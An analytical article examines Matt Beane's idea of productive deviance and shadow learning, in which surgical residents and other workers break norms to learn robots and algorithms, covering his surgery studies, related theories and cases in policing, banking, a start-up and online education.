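# Matt Beane's concept of productive deviance in learning to work with intelligent machines

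## Where the idea of productive deviance came from, to 2017

Productive deviance is rule breaking at work that an organization tolerates because the rule breakers get better results. The term comes from research on how people learn to use robots and other new machines. When these machines are introduced, the official training sometimes stops working, but a few people become skilled anyway, often by doing things they are not supposed to do.

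Matt Beane, who studies work and technology at the University of California, Santa Barbara, developed the idea of productive deviance in his doctoral dissertation on robotic surgery, which he finished at the MIT Sloan School of Management in 2017. He has since applied it to other workplaces that use what he calls intelligent machines, his term for robots, AI and advanced analytics.

The background to productive deviance is on-the-job learning, an old way of acquiring skill. A beginner does real work beside an expert, starting with the easy parts and taking on harder ones as the expert's trust grows. Surgeons have a rule for it, "see one, do one, teach one", which means watching an operation, performing it under supervision, then showing somebody else how. In surgery, the beginner is a resident, a qualified doctor in specialist training, and the expert is an attending, the senior surgeon responsible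 for the operation and for teaching the resident.

In open surgery, the attending surgeon needs a second pair of hands, so the resident gets practice even if no one is thinking about education. A surgical robot makes the attending less dependent on the resident, because one surgeon at a console can control the instruments alone. By July 2015, Beane had spent close to a thousand hours observing, and he wrote in Robohub's *Beyond safety* (2015) that residents were getting ten to twenty times less operating time. Every remedy he could see would challenge a professional norm.

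### What the definition includes

Beane's dissertation, *Operating in the shadows*, defined productive deviance as practices that challenge norms and policies but are "tolerated because they produce superior outcomes" in the work those norms and policies govern. The practice has to go against a norm or a policy, so a clever workaround that nobody would mind does not count. Someone with the power to object also has to let it go, and the reason has to be that it improves the work. A hospital that overlooks a star surgeon's tantrums because he brings in patients is tolerating deviance, but not the productive kind, because the tantrums do not improve his operations.

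Shadow learning is the part of productive deviance that concerns skill. Beane used the name for premature specialization, abstract rehearsal and undersupervised struggle, the practices by which a very few residents became confident and competent on the robot while the approved training was failing most of their peers.

The name fits the definition a little awkwardly, because toleration requires someone to notice the behavior, and a person who learns in the shadows is trying not to be noticed. Probably a supervisor sees that a resident has become unusually able and doesn't ask how. That is still a kind of toleration, though the supervisor knows very little about what he or she has tolerated.

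### Strain theory, with expertise as the goal

The sociologist Robert Merton's strain theory offers a general explanation of why conscientious people break the rules of a profession whose goals they share. *Stealing Fire* (Mainemelis, 2010) lays out the theory before adapting it to companies.

Merton started from two elements of any social structure: the goals that a culture holds out as worth striving for, and the norms that define acceptable ways of reaching them. People who have adopted a goal and have an acceptable way to reach it will generally conform. But a society can teach everyone the goal without being able to give everyone the means, a condition Merton called structural strain. Some of the people in this position then pursue the legitimate goal by illegitimate means. Merton considered this a normal, expected response and attributed it to people's situation rather than their character.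 He added that deviance will be more frequent where a society also cares more about reaching the goal than about enforcing the norms for how to reach it.

Expertise fits this scheme well. Residents and the people who train them share the goal of making residents competent surgeons. The accepted means is time spent operating beside an attending. The robot takes away most of that time but doesn't change the goal. Merton's theory predicts that some residents will start looking for other ways to practice, and those who succeeded in Beane's study had done so. The title of his 2019 journal article about them, *Shadow Learning: Building Robotic Surgical Skill When Approved Means Fail*, is close to a summary of strain theory.

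The robot put nearly all residents under the same strain, yet only a very few found a way around it. Strain theory explains the pressure on the group but not which residents succeed. Mainemelis, writing about companies, offers a partial answer. He expects employees with more autonomy to defy orders more often because they have more discretion, easier access to resources and more confidence that they can win others over. If hospitals work the same way, shadow learning would favor residents who already had more autonomy, which strain theory alone would not have predicted.

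### Neighboring ideas about breaking rules at work

Mainemelis was developing a theory of something narrower, creative deviance, in which an employee violates a manager's order to stop working on a new idea. A manager at 3M told an engineer to drop his research or lose his job, but the engineer went on to invent a tape slitter that the company later celebrated. A scientist at the Japanese firm Nichia kept defying the chief executive and produced the bright LED. These conflicts arise because companies urge all employees to have ideas but can pay to develop only some of them.

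Creative deviance and productive deviance differ in two ways. The creative deviant disobeys an explicit order, whereas residents are told to learn, not ordered to stop. Mainemelis also counts the act whatever its result, so an engineer who defies the boss and wastes a year's budget on a failed project is still a creative deviant. Beane's definition includes only violations that succeed, so a researcher who collects cases of productive deviance cannot learn from them how often the same violation goes wrong.

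A third idea, bootlegging, differs in motive. *Going Underground* uses the word for work on ideas that have no formal support and that employees often hide from senior management, but which they mean to benefit the company. A resident's motives are more mixed, because the skill benefits the resident first and the hospital only later, if at all. That ought to make shadow learning risky for the resident, since Mainemelis notes that stable organizations tend to punish a violation faster and harder when it benefits only the violator. Health-care researchers also use the similar term "positive deviance", often just to mean performing far better than average, which may not involve breaking any rules.

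Mainemelis also argues that an organization which values creativity over obedience can neither abolish the rule nor enforce it every time, so it enforces the rule selectively. It may punish, ignore or even reward a violation, or it may punish the disobedience while rewarding the resulting idea. This suits the organization, which gets a product if the idea succeeds, while the employee takes the blame if it fails. Toleration of this kind is much weaker than permission, and a resident who relied on it would have no protection if something went wrong.

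In *Constructive and Destructive Deviance in Organizations* (2003), Warren observed that management scholars had built separate literatures on good and bad deviance, although both concerned the same behavior, a departure from norms. She asked them to specify whose norms they meant and by what standard they were judging. Shadow learning illustrates her point, because Beane reported that each of the residents' practices allowed progress but also had unintended bad consequences for the profession. Whether to call such a practice productive depends on whether one considers its effects on the resident or on surgery as a whole.

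### The hospital with a bad robot

Trainees were only part of Beane's dissertation, which drew on a two-and-a-half-year qualitative and quantitative comparison of robotic and traditional surgery. In another chapter, he studied surgical teams that normally worked with new, well-maintained robots but occasionally had to use an old, under-maintained and unreliable one. Reliability was a serious concern at the time. Robohub reported that researchers had counted 8,061 malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths in records of robotic procedures from 2000 to 2013.

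Beane found that patients did just as well with the degraded robot. He attributed this to "compensatory work", the extra effort staff put in to make up for the machine, much of which other people neither saw nor valued. Working with the old robot was stressful, and he included this in his explanation, arguing that one cannot understand how people coordinate around poor equipment without considering their feelings.

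Compensation alone is not evidence of productive deviance. Cheatle, Pelikan and colleagues (2019), in *Sensing (Co)operations*, did fieldwork in two other teaching hospitals and found surgical teams adjusting to how a robot changes what they can see and feel. This is an ordinary part of robotic surgery and requires no rule breaking. The rule breaking is clearer in the title of a 2018 talk by Beane, which refers to "the Deviant Practices Required to Get Results from a Degraded Surgical Robot". By the time he published the study in *Administrative Science Quarterly* in 2023, the emphasis had moved to management. That version's title describes how "Fairtown Hospital" preserved its results "While Degrading its Older Surgical Robot", which attributes the robot's condition to the hospital.

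The finding of equal results also deserves some caution. Teams used the bad robot only occasionally, and serious complications are rare in most kinds of surgery, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest difference in harm. If schedulers sent easier patients to the old machine, that could also have hidden a difference.

### Telling the productive kind from the dangerous kind

But staff who keep getting good outcomes from a failing machine take away the hospital's reason to fix it.

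The sociologist Diane Vaughan made this pattern famous with her work on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded on January 28, 1986. NASA knew for years that the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets' joints, were not working properly. Engineers added a heat-resistant putty, and according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the agency came to accept the risk because the fixes seemed to work and the shuttle kept coming back. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance.

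Vaughan's 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* describes a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct, though people often retell the story as one of tolerated rule breaking that ended in disaster. Vaughan began with roughly that assumption herself, but found that the apparent violations were "actions completely consistent with NASA rules", as she put it in Times Higher Education. When a sign of danger appeared, officials acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each review took the previous decision as its baseline, so the standard kept shifting and no one had to break it.

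The two ideas therefore differ more than they seem to. Beane's residents broke a norm that had not changed, while NASA's engineers complied with one that had gradually shifted. This suggests that managers could check, before anyone knows the outcome, whether the people involved still recognize what they are doing as a violation. People who hide a practice presumably do, so secrecy is a sign that the norm is still in force. The check is weak, though, because people can knowingly break a rule and still hurt somebody, and secrecy prevents anyone from counting how often that happens.

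The difference in outcome data probably matters more. NASA's earlier shuttle flights had returned safely, and when engineers warned about the cold before Challenger's last launch, they did not have enough data to persuade the managers. Beane could compare patients treated on two kinds of robot. Surgeons repeat similar operations many times, so a hospital can in principle find out whether a forbidden practice does harm, provided it admits that the practice exists.

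Mainemelis would make a weaker claim. The management scholars Staw and Boettger argued that disobedience is valuable when the order is wrong and needless when the order is right. Mainemelis replied that when an idea is new, nobody can tell at the time whether the order is wrong, so the value of creative deviance is "inherently uncertain". The first resident to try a forbidden way of practicing faces a similar uncertainty, as do that resident's patients. Beane's definition can't help them, because deviance counts as productive only after it has led to better results.

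### The first ten to twenty years

Beane also wrote that productive deviance is likely to be especially important in the first ten to twenty years after a major technical change in surgical work. His two-and-a-half-year study was too short to observe such a period directly, but in a historical chapter of his dissertation he argued that surgeons have relied on productive deviance to adopt new technologies since the early 1800s.

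Surgeons have taken up a great deal since 1812, where *Two Hundred Years of Surgery* (2012) begins, when they had neither anesthesia nor antisepsis. The profession's culture also fits Beane's argument. London, in *Cutting Surgical Practices at the Joints*, describes a culture that prizes independence and individual initiative, and sharp disagreement over whether to impose more formal oversight on surgical innovation. But that culture also makes the historical claim hard to test, because where formal rules are few, a surgeon who tries something new may be defying custom or may be doing what good surgeons are supposed to do. And any history that starts from the technologies surgeons kept will tend to leave out the rule breakers whose experiments hurt people and went no further.

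In the early years of robotic surgery, robotic prostate operations rose from 617 in 2003 to 37,753 in 2009. UC San Diego's *Rapid Surgical Innovation Puts Patients at Risk for Medical Errors* reports that the risk of harm to patients doubled in 2005 or 2006 (it gives both years). This falls inside Beane's window and supports his claim that established ways of working fail in the early years, but it does not show that breaking rules helped. Kellogg Parsons, the surgeon who led the research, drew nearly the opposite lesson and called for standardized training and for rules on who is competent to operate. On his account, hospitals had too few rules for the new machine, so the rules that surgeons might have broken productively did not yet exist.

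The far end of the window is less certain. American regulators cleared the da Vinci, the dominant surgical robot, for general use in 2000, so Beane did his fieldwork in its second decade and could not have seen the need for deviance fade. His article *Today's Robotic Surgery Turns Surgical Trainees into Spectators* appeared in 2022, twenty-two years after the robot was cleared. The estimate could still hold if the count starts at mass adoption in the mid-2000s, but then much depends on a starting date that nobody has fixed. It seems more likely that the machine's age is the wrong measure, and that the need for shadow learning lasts until a profession has rebuilt its training around the machine, which could take well over twenty years.

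## How trainee surgeons learned the robot against the rules, 2018 to 2019

Beane turned his dissertation chapter on residents into a journal article, *Shadow Learning*, which combines two studies. In the first, he spent two years at five hospitals comparing how residents learned open surgery with how they learned robotic surgery. In the second, he conducted blinded interviews about learning at 13 more top-tier teaching hospitals. *Administrative Science Quarterly* published the article online in 2018 and in print in March 2019.

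Descriptions of the fieldwork vary. Beane gives the most exact figures in an IEEE Spectrum article, which the robotics blog SurgRob republished as *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022). He observed 94 operations at the five hospitals, lasting 478 hours in total, or about five hours each. The "close to a thousand hours" he had reported in 2015 presumably included time outside the operating room. UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020) reports that he observed hundreds of procedures over thousands of hours, which is hard to reconcile with his count of 94.

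The number of hospitals presents a similar problem. In *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines*, a reprint of his 2019 Harvard Business Review article, Beane (2020) refers to two years of watching surgeons and residents at 18 hospitals, but he observed at only five of them and the other 13 were interview sites. This matters because an interviewer, unlike an observer, can't see how long a resident operates and must rely on what people remember and are willing to admit.

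### Why the approved method failed

The Harvard Business Review article opens with a senior resident called Kristen wheeling in a patient for open prostate surgery at 6:30 one morning. She and the attending both work with their hands in the patient, Kristen leading, until he backs away and leaves her to close. She finishes by 8:15, after letting a junior resident sew the last line of stitches.

Six months later Kristen has another prostate patient, and this time the attending surgeon uses the robot. They sit at a console 15 feet from the patient. He can do the whole operation himself and does most of it, because he knows Kristen would be slower and make more mistakes. She will be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes of the four hours.

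Kristen's fifteen minutes are a sixteenth of the procedure. If she would have operated for nearly all of an open procedure, her practice time has fallen by a factor of 16, which is within Beane's estimate of ten to twenty. But Kristen is an illustration, and neither the Harvard Business Review article nor UC Santa Barbara explains how Beane arrived at his numbers.

The practice residents did get was also worse. If a resident slipped, the attending could tap a touch screen and take over, and everyone in the room would know. Beane calls this style "helicopter" teaching. Surgeons corrected residents often and in public, and periodically took back the controls. A resident who loses the controls at the first error doesn't learn how to recover from one, and Beane considers recovery among the most important things a trainee has to learn. When they weren't at the controls, residents held a tool that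 cleared smoke and fluid, or watched from a second console.

Hospitals had also added robotic surgery to the curriculum without making enough time for it. Residents had to learn both open and robotic techniques for the same operations, and often mastered neither.

Surgical educators independently described the same difficulty. *Is Robotic Surgery Highlighting Critical Gaps in Resident Training?* (2018) points to the distance from the patient, the separation of trainer and trainee, and the surgeon's reduced dependence on help. Green, Mahuron and colleagues (2019), in *Integrating Robotic Technology Into Resident Training*, interviewed 24 robotic surgeons at a national meeting in 2017 to find ways to fit the robot into an apprenticeship. Beane's contribution was to ask how a few residents had become good anyway.

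### Premature specialization

Some residents had sought access to a robot in medical school, and sometimes before it, neglecting other subjects or their personal lives to do so. They often got access through a research project or a mentor. This went against the norm that surgeons train generally before they specialize. It worked because it gave them a head start of months or years on residents who waited for their robotic rotation.

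Learning this way could put patients at risk. When a surgeon nicks a vein or cuts through a tumor during a robotic operation, the team may have to undock the robot quickly, open the patient up and fix the problem by hand. Beane writes in the article on SurgRob that his data "strongly suggest" these residents will not be ready for that. The worry is reasonable, though he describes no case in which one of them failed at it. It also applies to residents who broke no norms. *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a review of robotic gallbladder surgery, reports concern that robotic work may crowd out conventional keyhole skills in ordinary training, particularly as surgeons switch to open surgery less often.

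Beane mentions that a resident who decides early against a career in robotic surgery may specialize away from it by keeping her robotic rotation to a minimum.

### Abstract rehearsal

Residents also practiced away from patients, on simulators and with recordings of surgery. One told Beane that he had watched a one-hour video perhaps 200 times. In a TED talk, Beane put the total practice time at "hundreds of extra hours". Some trainees took time from their formal duties to record and annotate expert operations. They learned a good deal from this because they had to classify each phase, technique and type of failure.

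Practicing on a simulator counted as deviant because the profession prized concrete, true-to-life rehearsal and expected residents to learn in the operating room. The simulator made residents fluent in the basic controls, so they wasted less of their few minutes at the console.

Recordings and simulators were imperfect substitutes for operating. Surgeons tend to publish recordings of operations that went well, and some senior surgeons told Beane that the simulators included too few of the ways in which errors compound. The da Vinci's simulation software also often ran only on the real console, so a resident had to wait for an empty operating room, which usually meant staying into the evening. Most residents did not neglect their other duties to find the time.

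A few residents also took technical questions, such as when to clear smoke from the surgical field, to the best scrub technicians, known as "superscrubs". They were not supposed to do this, and often the attending did not know. Scrub technicians pass instruments and prepare patients, and they see the whole patient and all of the robot's arms. The superscrubs have watched thousands of procedures.

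### Undersupervised struggle

The riskiest practice was for trainees to operate on patients near the limit of their own ability with little expert help. They mainly arranged this by working under a "superstar" surgeon who was officially in charge of several operations at once and came in only for the hardest part of each, or by going where people knew less about the robot.

Urology residents were well placed to do this because their specialty had by far the most robotic experience. When they rotated into departments with less proficient attendings, their elite training gave them a reputation that their limited practice hardly justified. The attendings were less able to notice flaws in the residents' work, let them operate more and sometimes even asked their advice. Surgeons at mid-tier hospitals were also under less pressure to finish quickly, so they could more easily let a slow trainee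 operate.

This practice broke custom and also written hospital policy, which required expert supervision. The rule still has some force. The body that accredits American residencies issued 36 citations to surgery programs over supervision in 2024–25, up from 19 a year earlier (Srivastava and Fox, *Review Committee for Surgery Update*, 2026). Those citations cover all surgery, robotic or not.

Residents told Beane that they were often tense and nervous in these operations. He concluded that they learned through this struggle, because nobody took the controls away and they had to resolve difficulties themselves. But the patient had a less experienced operator and less expert oversight than hospital policy called for.

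Beane states in *Shadow Learning* that the practices were "neither punished nor forbidden". This seems at odds with a policy that required supervision, and with his warning to managers that shadow learners may lose status and practice time. Perhaps he means that nobody enforced the rule against these residents, which would fit his idea of tolerated deviance. The three practices also differ greatly in how deviant they are. A resident who watches videos at night goes against a professional preference, while one who operates without the required supervision exposes a patient to a risk the rule is meant to prevent.

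### How a head start grew

Beane describes the practices as interconnected, and they seem to have reinforced one another. A medical student who found a robotic mentor could start rehearsing sooner. A resident who had rehearsed handled the controls smoothly, which might persuade an attending to allow more console time. That extra time improved the resident's skills further, and attendings are more willing to let a skilled resident work alone.

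A hospital performs a limited number of robotic operations, and attendings hand over only part of each, so when the most promising resident gets more time at the controls, the others get less. Giving the controls to the resident least likely to make a mistake is sensible for the current patient, but when every attending does it, most of the cohort falls behind, even if no attending is unfair.

Beane warned of hyperspecialization among the few trainees who succeeded in learning the robot, and of a supply of experts that was shrinking relative to demand. Demand was growing, with UC Santa Barbara citing an estimate of 693,000 robot-assisted operations in the United States in 2017, 73 percent more than in 2012. Hospitals were advertising their robots to compete for patients. Residents who had missed out on practice still finished their training licensed to use the robot, so a shortage of expertise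 could have existed without an apparent shortage of surgeons.

### What the design can show

For the interview study, senior surgeons picked out trainees they considered high-performing and others they considered average. If Beane had interviewed only successful residents, he could not have known whether their peers had done the same things without success. The blinding presumably kept him from knowing which kind of trainee he was interviewing, and so kept his expectations from influencing what he heard.

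The comparison still can't establish whether the skill or the practices came first. If attendings leave good residents alone, undersupervised struggle is partly a result of skill as well as a cause of it. An unusually ambitious resident might put in long hours on the simulator and would probably have done well anyway. The fieldwork helps somewhat, because Beane could watch events unfold over two years, but very few residents at those hospitals succeeded. The practices plausibly built skill, since they gave practice to people who had almost none, but it is unknown how much of the gap between high-performing and average residents they explain.

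The nominations relied on senior surgeons' opinions of who was competent, and Beane's urology residents show how a resident's reputation can mislead an attending. The nominating surgeons knew the robot better than those attendings did, but they too may have favored residents who seemed confident.

A more controlled study supports part of his argument. *Balancing the scales* (Johnson, Hays and colleagues, 2026) followed 39 University of Chicago residents through a mandatory two-week course of simulation, suturing drills and practice operations on artificial tissue. A surgeon scored videos of their work without knowing whose it was. At the start, residents who had already done ten or more robotic cases did clearly better than those who had done two or fewer. By the end, previous console experience no longer predicted the score, and half of the top performers had begun in the bottom quarter.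 These results suggest that the early differences came largely from access rather than talent, as Beane's account would imply, and that two weeks of equal access can erase the advantage of earlier experience, at least on tests without a patient.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns patient harm. Beane concedes in the Harvard Business Review article that shadow learning can cause "waste and even harm", but neither that article nor the one on SurgRob gives complication rates for undersupervised operations. The patient outcomes in Beane's dissertation concerned the badly maintained robot. The result he documents for shadow learning is a more capable resident. That is enough to call the practice productive for training surgeons, but not for the operations themselves.

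*Robotic Cholecystectomy* concludes that trainees in approved programs can take part in robotic gallbladder surgery without raising complication rates, provided the program is structured. This finding does not cover trainees who learned outside structured programs, the group of most interest here.

### Whether the barrier remains in 2025 and 2026

Researchers can now use data from the robot to measure what Beane had to estimate. In *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators*, Guo, Elharake and colleagues (2026) used data that the da Vinci recorded during 59 lung operations at Ohio State University in 2022 and 2023. Senior trainees did the operating for 23 percent of the time the instruments were in active use, and junior trainees for 2 percent. The seniors did 42 percent of the easiest step but only 14 percent of the dissection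 around the pulmonary artery.

Conditions there were favorable. Each operation had two consoles, the attendings were past their own learning curve, and trainees had to assist at ten cases and pass 13 simulator modules before they could operate. The figure for senior trainees is well above Kristen's 6 percent but still low for people close to independent practice, even allowing for several who were visiting from another specialty. Patients lost slightly more blood when trainees did more of the work, but there was no significant link to longer operations, higher costs or longer hospital stays. This weakens one of the attendings' reasons for keeping the controls, though the sample is small and the researchers could not adjust for the difficulty of each case.

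The same article cites evidence that the robot was not solely to blame for residents' lack of practice. In American veterans' hospitals, residents were the primary surgeon in 3.7 percent of thoracic operations in 2004 and 0.5 percent in 2019. Their share also fell in most other surgical subspecialties. Kristen may have been given more to do on her first morning than residents were in much of their open surgery.

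Trainees in European surveys reported even less time at the console. Del Giudice, Santarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic surgery across surgical specialties*, surveyed 735 Italian residents and early-career surgeons in early 2025. Sixty-two percent reported that only the expert operated at the console, ranging from 42 percent in urology to 72 percent in general surgery, and the median respondent did no console procedures in a typical month. The survey recruited through mailing lists and social media, so dissatisfied trainees may have been more likely to respond. But in *Exploring needs, prevalence and experience with robotic-assisted surgery training among residents*, a survey of 148 Dutch surgical residents, 86 percent had never been the first console surgeon. Nineteen percent had encountered the robot before residency, for example as researchers, which is one of the routes Beane's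 early specialists took.

Northern England is a useful test because it has had a formal program since 2023, with a final phase of at least 20 supervised console cases. *Robotic Surgical Training in the Northern Deanery* (Saunders, Green and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 60 trainees there in late 2025. The eight in their last two years of training had done all or part of 12 console cases on average, but the median was 2.5. A few of them had done most of the operating, as one would expect if trainees who start ahead get further ahead, although eight is a small sample. Trainees complained of competing for the console with one another, with fellows and even with consultants who were still learning.

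Formal curricula are spreading. Stanford's *General Surgery Premieres New Robotic Surgery Curriculum* (2025) announced requirements that residents must meet before they operate at the console. In *National multi-specialty robotic surgery training curriculum and implementation for UK surgical residents* (2026), Francis, Shakir and colleagues sought expert agreement on a national program. Johnson and colleagues report that the US accrediting body still has no standard robotic curriculum that residencies must teach. It has begun asking general surgery residents whether their program prepares them for robotic procedures.

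The barrier remains, but the norms around it have changed. Beane classed simulation as a departure from the proper way to learn, but it is now a condition of entry at Ohio State, and Johnson and colleagues argue that using supervised patient care for practice is no longer acceptable. Abstract rehearsal has largely stopped being deviant, though access to it has improved less. Only 35 percent of the trainees in northern England had finished the console simulation modules, and one explained that the robot was free only overnight, so practice was possible only on night shifts.

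## Policing, banking and warehouses, 2019 to 2021

In a September 2019 Harvard Business Review article, Beane extended his argument beyond surgery, claiming that people in many occupations faced the same barriers to learning as surgical residents and that some got around them in similarly deviant ways. For these occupations, he relied on other researchers' fieldwork on intelligent machines in investment banking, policing, online education and an internet start-up.

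Those researchers were pursuing their own questions, so they had no particular reason to exaggerate shadow learning. But Beane already had the idea when he chose the cases, and a handful of cases that fit a pattern can't establish his claim that the obstacles are "widespread".

If he is right, the problem is large, because companies depend on learning on the job but rarely fund or manage it. He cites a 2011 Accenture survey in which only one worker in five had learned any new job skill through formal training in the previous five years.

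### Four obstacles and four responses

Beane blames the obstacles mostly on how organizations use the machines. One obstacle is that managers move trainees away from their "learning edge", the work that is almost too hard for them, because beginners are slow and make mistakes. Another is that experts lose contact with the work. A surgeon at a console won't know that a robot arm has hit the patient's head unless somebody tells her, so she gets less practice at judging the whole situation. Organizations also expect people to master the new method while keeping up the old one, which Beane calls methodological overload. Finally, they presume the standard way of learning still works and keep relying on it when it doesn't.

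Beane also sorts people's responses into four kinds. Some people seek struggle, finding work near the limit of their ability that nobody will take away from them. Some tap frontline know-how by questioning the people closest to the job, as residents did with the superscrubs. Others redesign roles, changing who does which tasks or what counts as doing them well. Others curate solutions, collecting recordings, notes and tips that help them and their colleagues learn.

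Redesigning roles fits least well with the rest. In Beane's hospital example, a group of nurses liked the technical troubleshooting in robotic operations and secretly avoided open surgery. The nurses who assigned staff noticed these preferences and worked around blanket staffing policies to accommodate them. Colleagues tolerated this rule breaking, but the nurses who benefited also gave up practice at open surgery. Their behavior looks more like choosing a specialty than learning a skill that the approved methods had failed to teach.

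### Predictive policing in Los Angeles

The police case comes from Sarah Brayne, a sociologist at the University of Texas at Austin. For a 2017 article in the American Sociological Review, she spent two and a half years studying how the Los Angeles Police Department used data for surveillance, interviewing and observing 75 people. Her research covered officers' learning only indirectly.

The department began using PredPol, a crime prediction program, in 2012, and ten divisions had it by March 2015. The software is based on the idea that after a crime, the area immediately around it is at greater risk of another. It uses the type, place and time of past crimes to pick out boxes 500 feet on a side where crime is most likely. Officers got a printed map of the boxes at the start of a shift, and supervisors encouraged them to spend time there when they weren't answering calls. Officers decided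 what to do in the boxes and how long to stay, and they reported their own minutes there.

Beane treats this as a failure of the standard way of learning. Police have traditionally learned new techniques through a little formal instruction and a lot of experience on the beat, and many chiefs assumed that officers would learn to use the forecasts the same way. These chiefs didn't want to tell officers what to do inside a box, partly out of respect for their judgment and partly for fear of seeming to micromanage them. As a result, many officers never understood how to use PredPol or how it might help them, so they dismissed it. The department still held them accountable for following PredPol's assignments.

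The usual measures of productivity made matters worse. Supervisors judged officers by arrests, citations and field interview cards, which record contacts with people who seem suspicious. An officer who sat in a box often came back with none. A few chiefs therefore began to praise officers, in public and in private, for learning to work with the assignments. One captain told officers to sit where the probability of a crime was high, and said that coming in "with a zero", meaning no crimes, was a success.

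When a shift ends with zero crimes, the patrol car may have deterred a burglar, or the forecast may have been wrong and no burglar was coming. Officers who are praised in both cases have a reason to stay in the box but can't tell whether they are getting better at using it. The captain's measure may still have helped the people who lived there. In a separate Los Angeles program that Brayne describes, each police contact added a point to a person's risk score, and an officer explained that a stop for jaywalking one day and another for a missed turn signal the next would add two points. Rewarding officers for quiet shifts at least gave them less reason to make such stops.

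### What Brayne concluded about police resistance

Brayne explains the resistance differently from Beane. In a 2021 interview on the podcast Probable Causation (*Bonus Episode 7*), she said patrol officers resisted more than managers did because they saw the technology as deskilling them and tightening managers' control. On her first ride-along, a sergeant typed in his location by hand. Every car had a locator that could report its position every five seconds, but the department had left them off because the police union objected.

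Brayne and Christin (2021), in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, reached a similar conclusion from fieldwork in a large urban police department and a criminal court. Police and legal professionals resented the algorithms because they feared deskilling and closer surveillance by managers, and they resisted through foot-dragging and obscuring data. Brayne and Christin also concluded that predictive technologies move discretion to parts of an organization where it is less visible and less accountable, rather than removing it.

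The difference affects what a police chief should do. If officers dismissed PredPol because nobody had taught them to use it, better teaching might win them over. If they were defending their autonomy, they could understand the software perfectly and still resist it. Both could be true of the same department, but poor training doesn't easily explain the union's objection to the locators. Beane also lists faulty data entry among the consequences of failed learning, but some of it may have been the deliberate obscuring of data that Brayne and Christin describe.

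Some officers made fun of their captain's trust in the software by buying him a Ouija board, according to The Intercept's *How the LAPD and Palantir Use Data to Justify Racist Policing* (2021), an article about Brayne's book. Later evidence from another city suggests that their doubts may have been justified. The Markup's *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023), also published by Wired, examined 23,631 predictions that PredPol's maker generated for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018, and found that they rarely matched reported crimes. A police source said that the department had hardly used the software, if at all, and had dropped it for that reason, so it is unlikely that patrols had prevented the predicted crimes.

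Los Angeles ended its PredPol contract in April 2020, seven months after Beane's article appeared. The Intercept reported that the department cited the pandemic's financial constraints, so the decision is not itself evidence that the forecasts were bad. Beane had written that the captains were preparing police for a future with intelligent machines whether or not PredPol lasted, but a benefit defined that way is very hard to check. Productive deviance depends on better results, and neither Beane nor Brayne reports that the captains' praise led to any.

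### The bankers who worked together

Callen Anthony of New York University studied an investment bank that used algorithms to help value companies in mergers and acquisitions. In Beane's account of her research, the bank was increasingly separating its junior analysts from its senior partners. The analysts pulled raw reports from systems that scraped the web for financial data, and the partners interpreted them. This kept inexperienced people away from delicate client work and saved the partners time on explanations, but it also prevented the analysts from learning how to value a company.

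One group ignored the emerging practice. Its junior analysts still pulled the reports, but then sat with the partners and worked on the analysis too. This slowed the process, and because the analysts had to use a wider range of methods very quickly, they made mistakes that were hard to catch. But they also came to understand the companies and industries and learned to manage a valuation from start to finish, which prepared them for more senior jobs.

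The group also discovered that the software packages, which the bankers had been treating as interchangeable, sometimes gave valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars. Beane suggests that the bank might never have learned this if the analysts had stayed in their separate role. Perhaps so, but the bank could also have learned it by comparing two packages' valuations of the same company.

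This is the best of Beane's cases outside surgery, because the rule breaking improved the work as well as the analysts' skills. A bank that doesn't know how much its valuations depend on its choice of software has a more serious problem than undertrained analysts. Still, Beane doesn't report how many mistakes the group made or whether any reached a client, so it's unclear whether the group's valuations were better overall.

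Beane classes both the bankers' behavior and that of the residents who operated with too little supervision as seeking struggle, but the two are nearly opposites. The residents learned because the attending was out of the room or knew too little to interfere, while the analysts learned because the partners were sitting next to them. The analysts were doing ordinary on-the-job learning, which had become deviant only because the bank was abandoning it.

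### A start-up and an online course platform

Benjamin Shestakofsky, now at the University of Pennsylvania, studied a start-up that used machine learning to match local laborers with jobs. When the algorithms made poor matches, managers in San Francisco hired people in the Philippines to do the matching by hand, and they assigned customer support to another group in Las Vegas. This freed the managers to raise money and hire engineers, but it cut them off from their customers' problems. A few managers spent time with the workers in both places anyway. What they learned helped the company improve its data and persuaded them to put more resources into the user interface.

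Shreeharsh Kelkar, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied professors who were building courses on edX, an online education platform. They had to learn its tools and interpret its statistics on student behavior while teaching their ordinary classes, and the tools and expectations changed almost daily. Instructors at poorer institutions experimented, recorded their failures and successes, and shared the results informally online. A better-funded group of early users at leading universities secretly traded advice on how to get money, staff and platform changes from edX.

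### Whether all of this is deviance

The cases look less alike when compared question by question. The table follows Beane's account and includes the surgical residents for comparison.

| Case | Who departed from which rule or norm | Hidden? | Skill gained | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | Residents, from training norms and sometimes supervision policy | Mostly | Operating with the robot | Possibly patients, and residents who got less practice |
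| Banking | Analysts and partners, from an emerging division of labor | Unclear | Managing a whole valuation | The bank, in time and errors, and possibly its clients |
| Policing | Captains, from the usual measures of productivity | No, some of the praise was public | Unclear | Captains, who risked seeming to encourage bad policing |
| Start-up | Managers, from an expectation that they focus on money and hiring | No sign of it | Understanding workers' and customers' problems | Managers, in time |
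| edX, poorer institutions | Instructors, from no clear rule, though their institutions were ambivalent | No, they shared their work online | Building online courses | Instructors, in time |
| edX, early users | Professors, from no rule that Beane names | Yes | Getting support from edX | Perhaps instructors with less influence |

A captain who praises a quiet shift departs from a norm, since many police thought that an officer with no arrests was doing the job badly. But captains have some authority to decide what good work is. An officer who sits in the box as instructed obeys both the captain and the software, so the person doing the learning has broken no rule. The article's abstract includes police officers among those who were working out "deviant" work-arounds on their own, but Beane describes deviance by their superiors. In Brayne's research, the officers' own deviance consisted of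 avoiding the technology.

The start-up managers are an even weaker example of deviance. They neglected one priority for another, and Beane mentions no rule against talking to support staff. It is hard to imagine an investor objecting once the product improved. Counting a manager's visit to the people who handle complaints as deviance would make much of good management deviant too.

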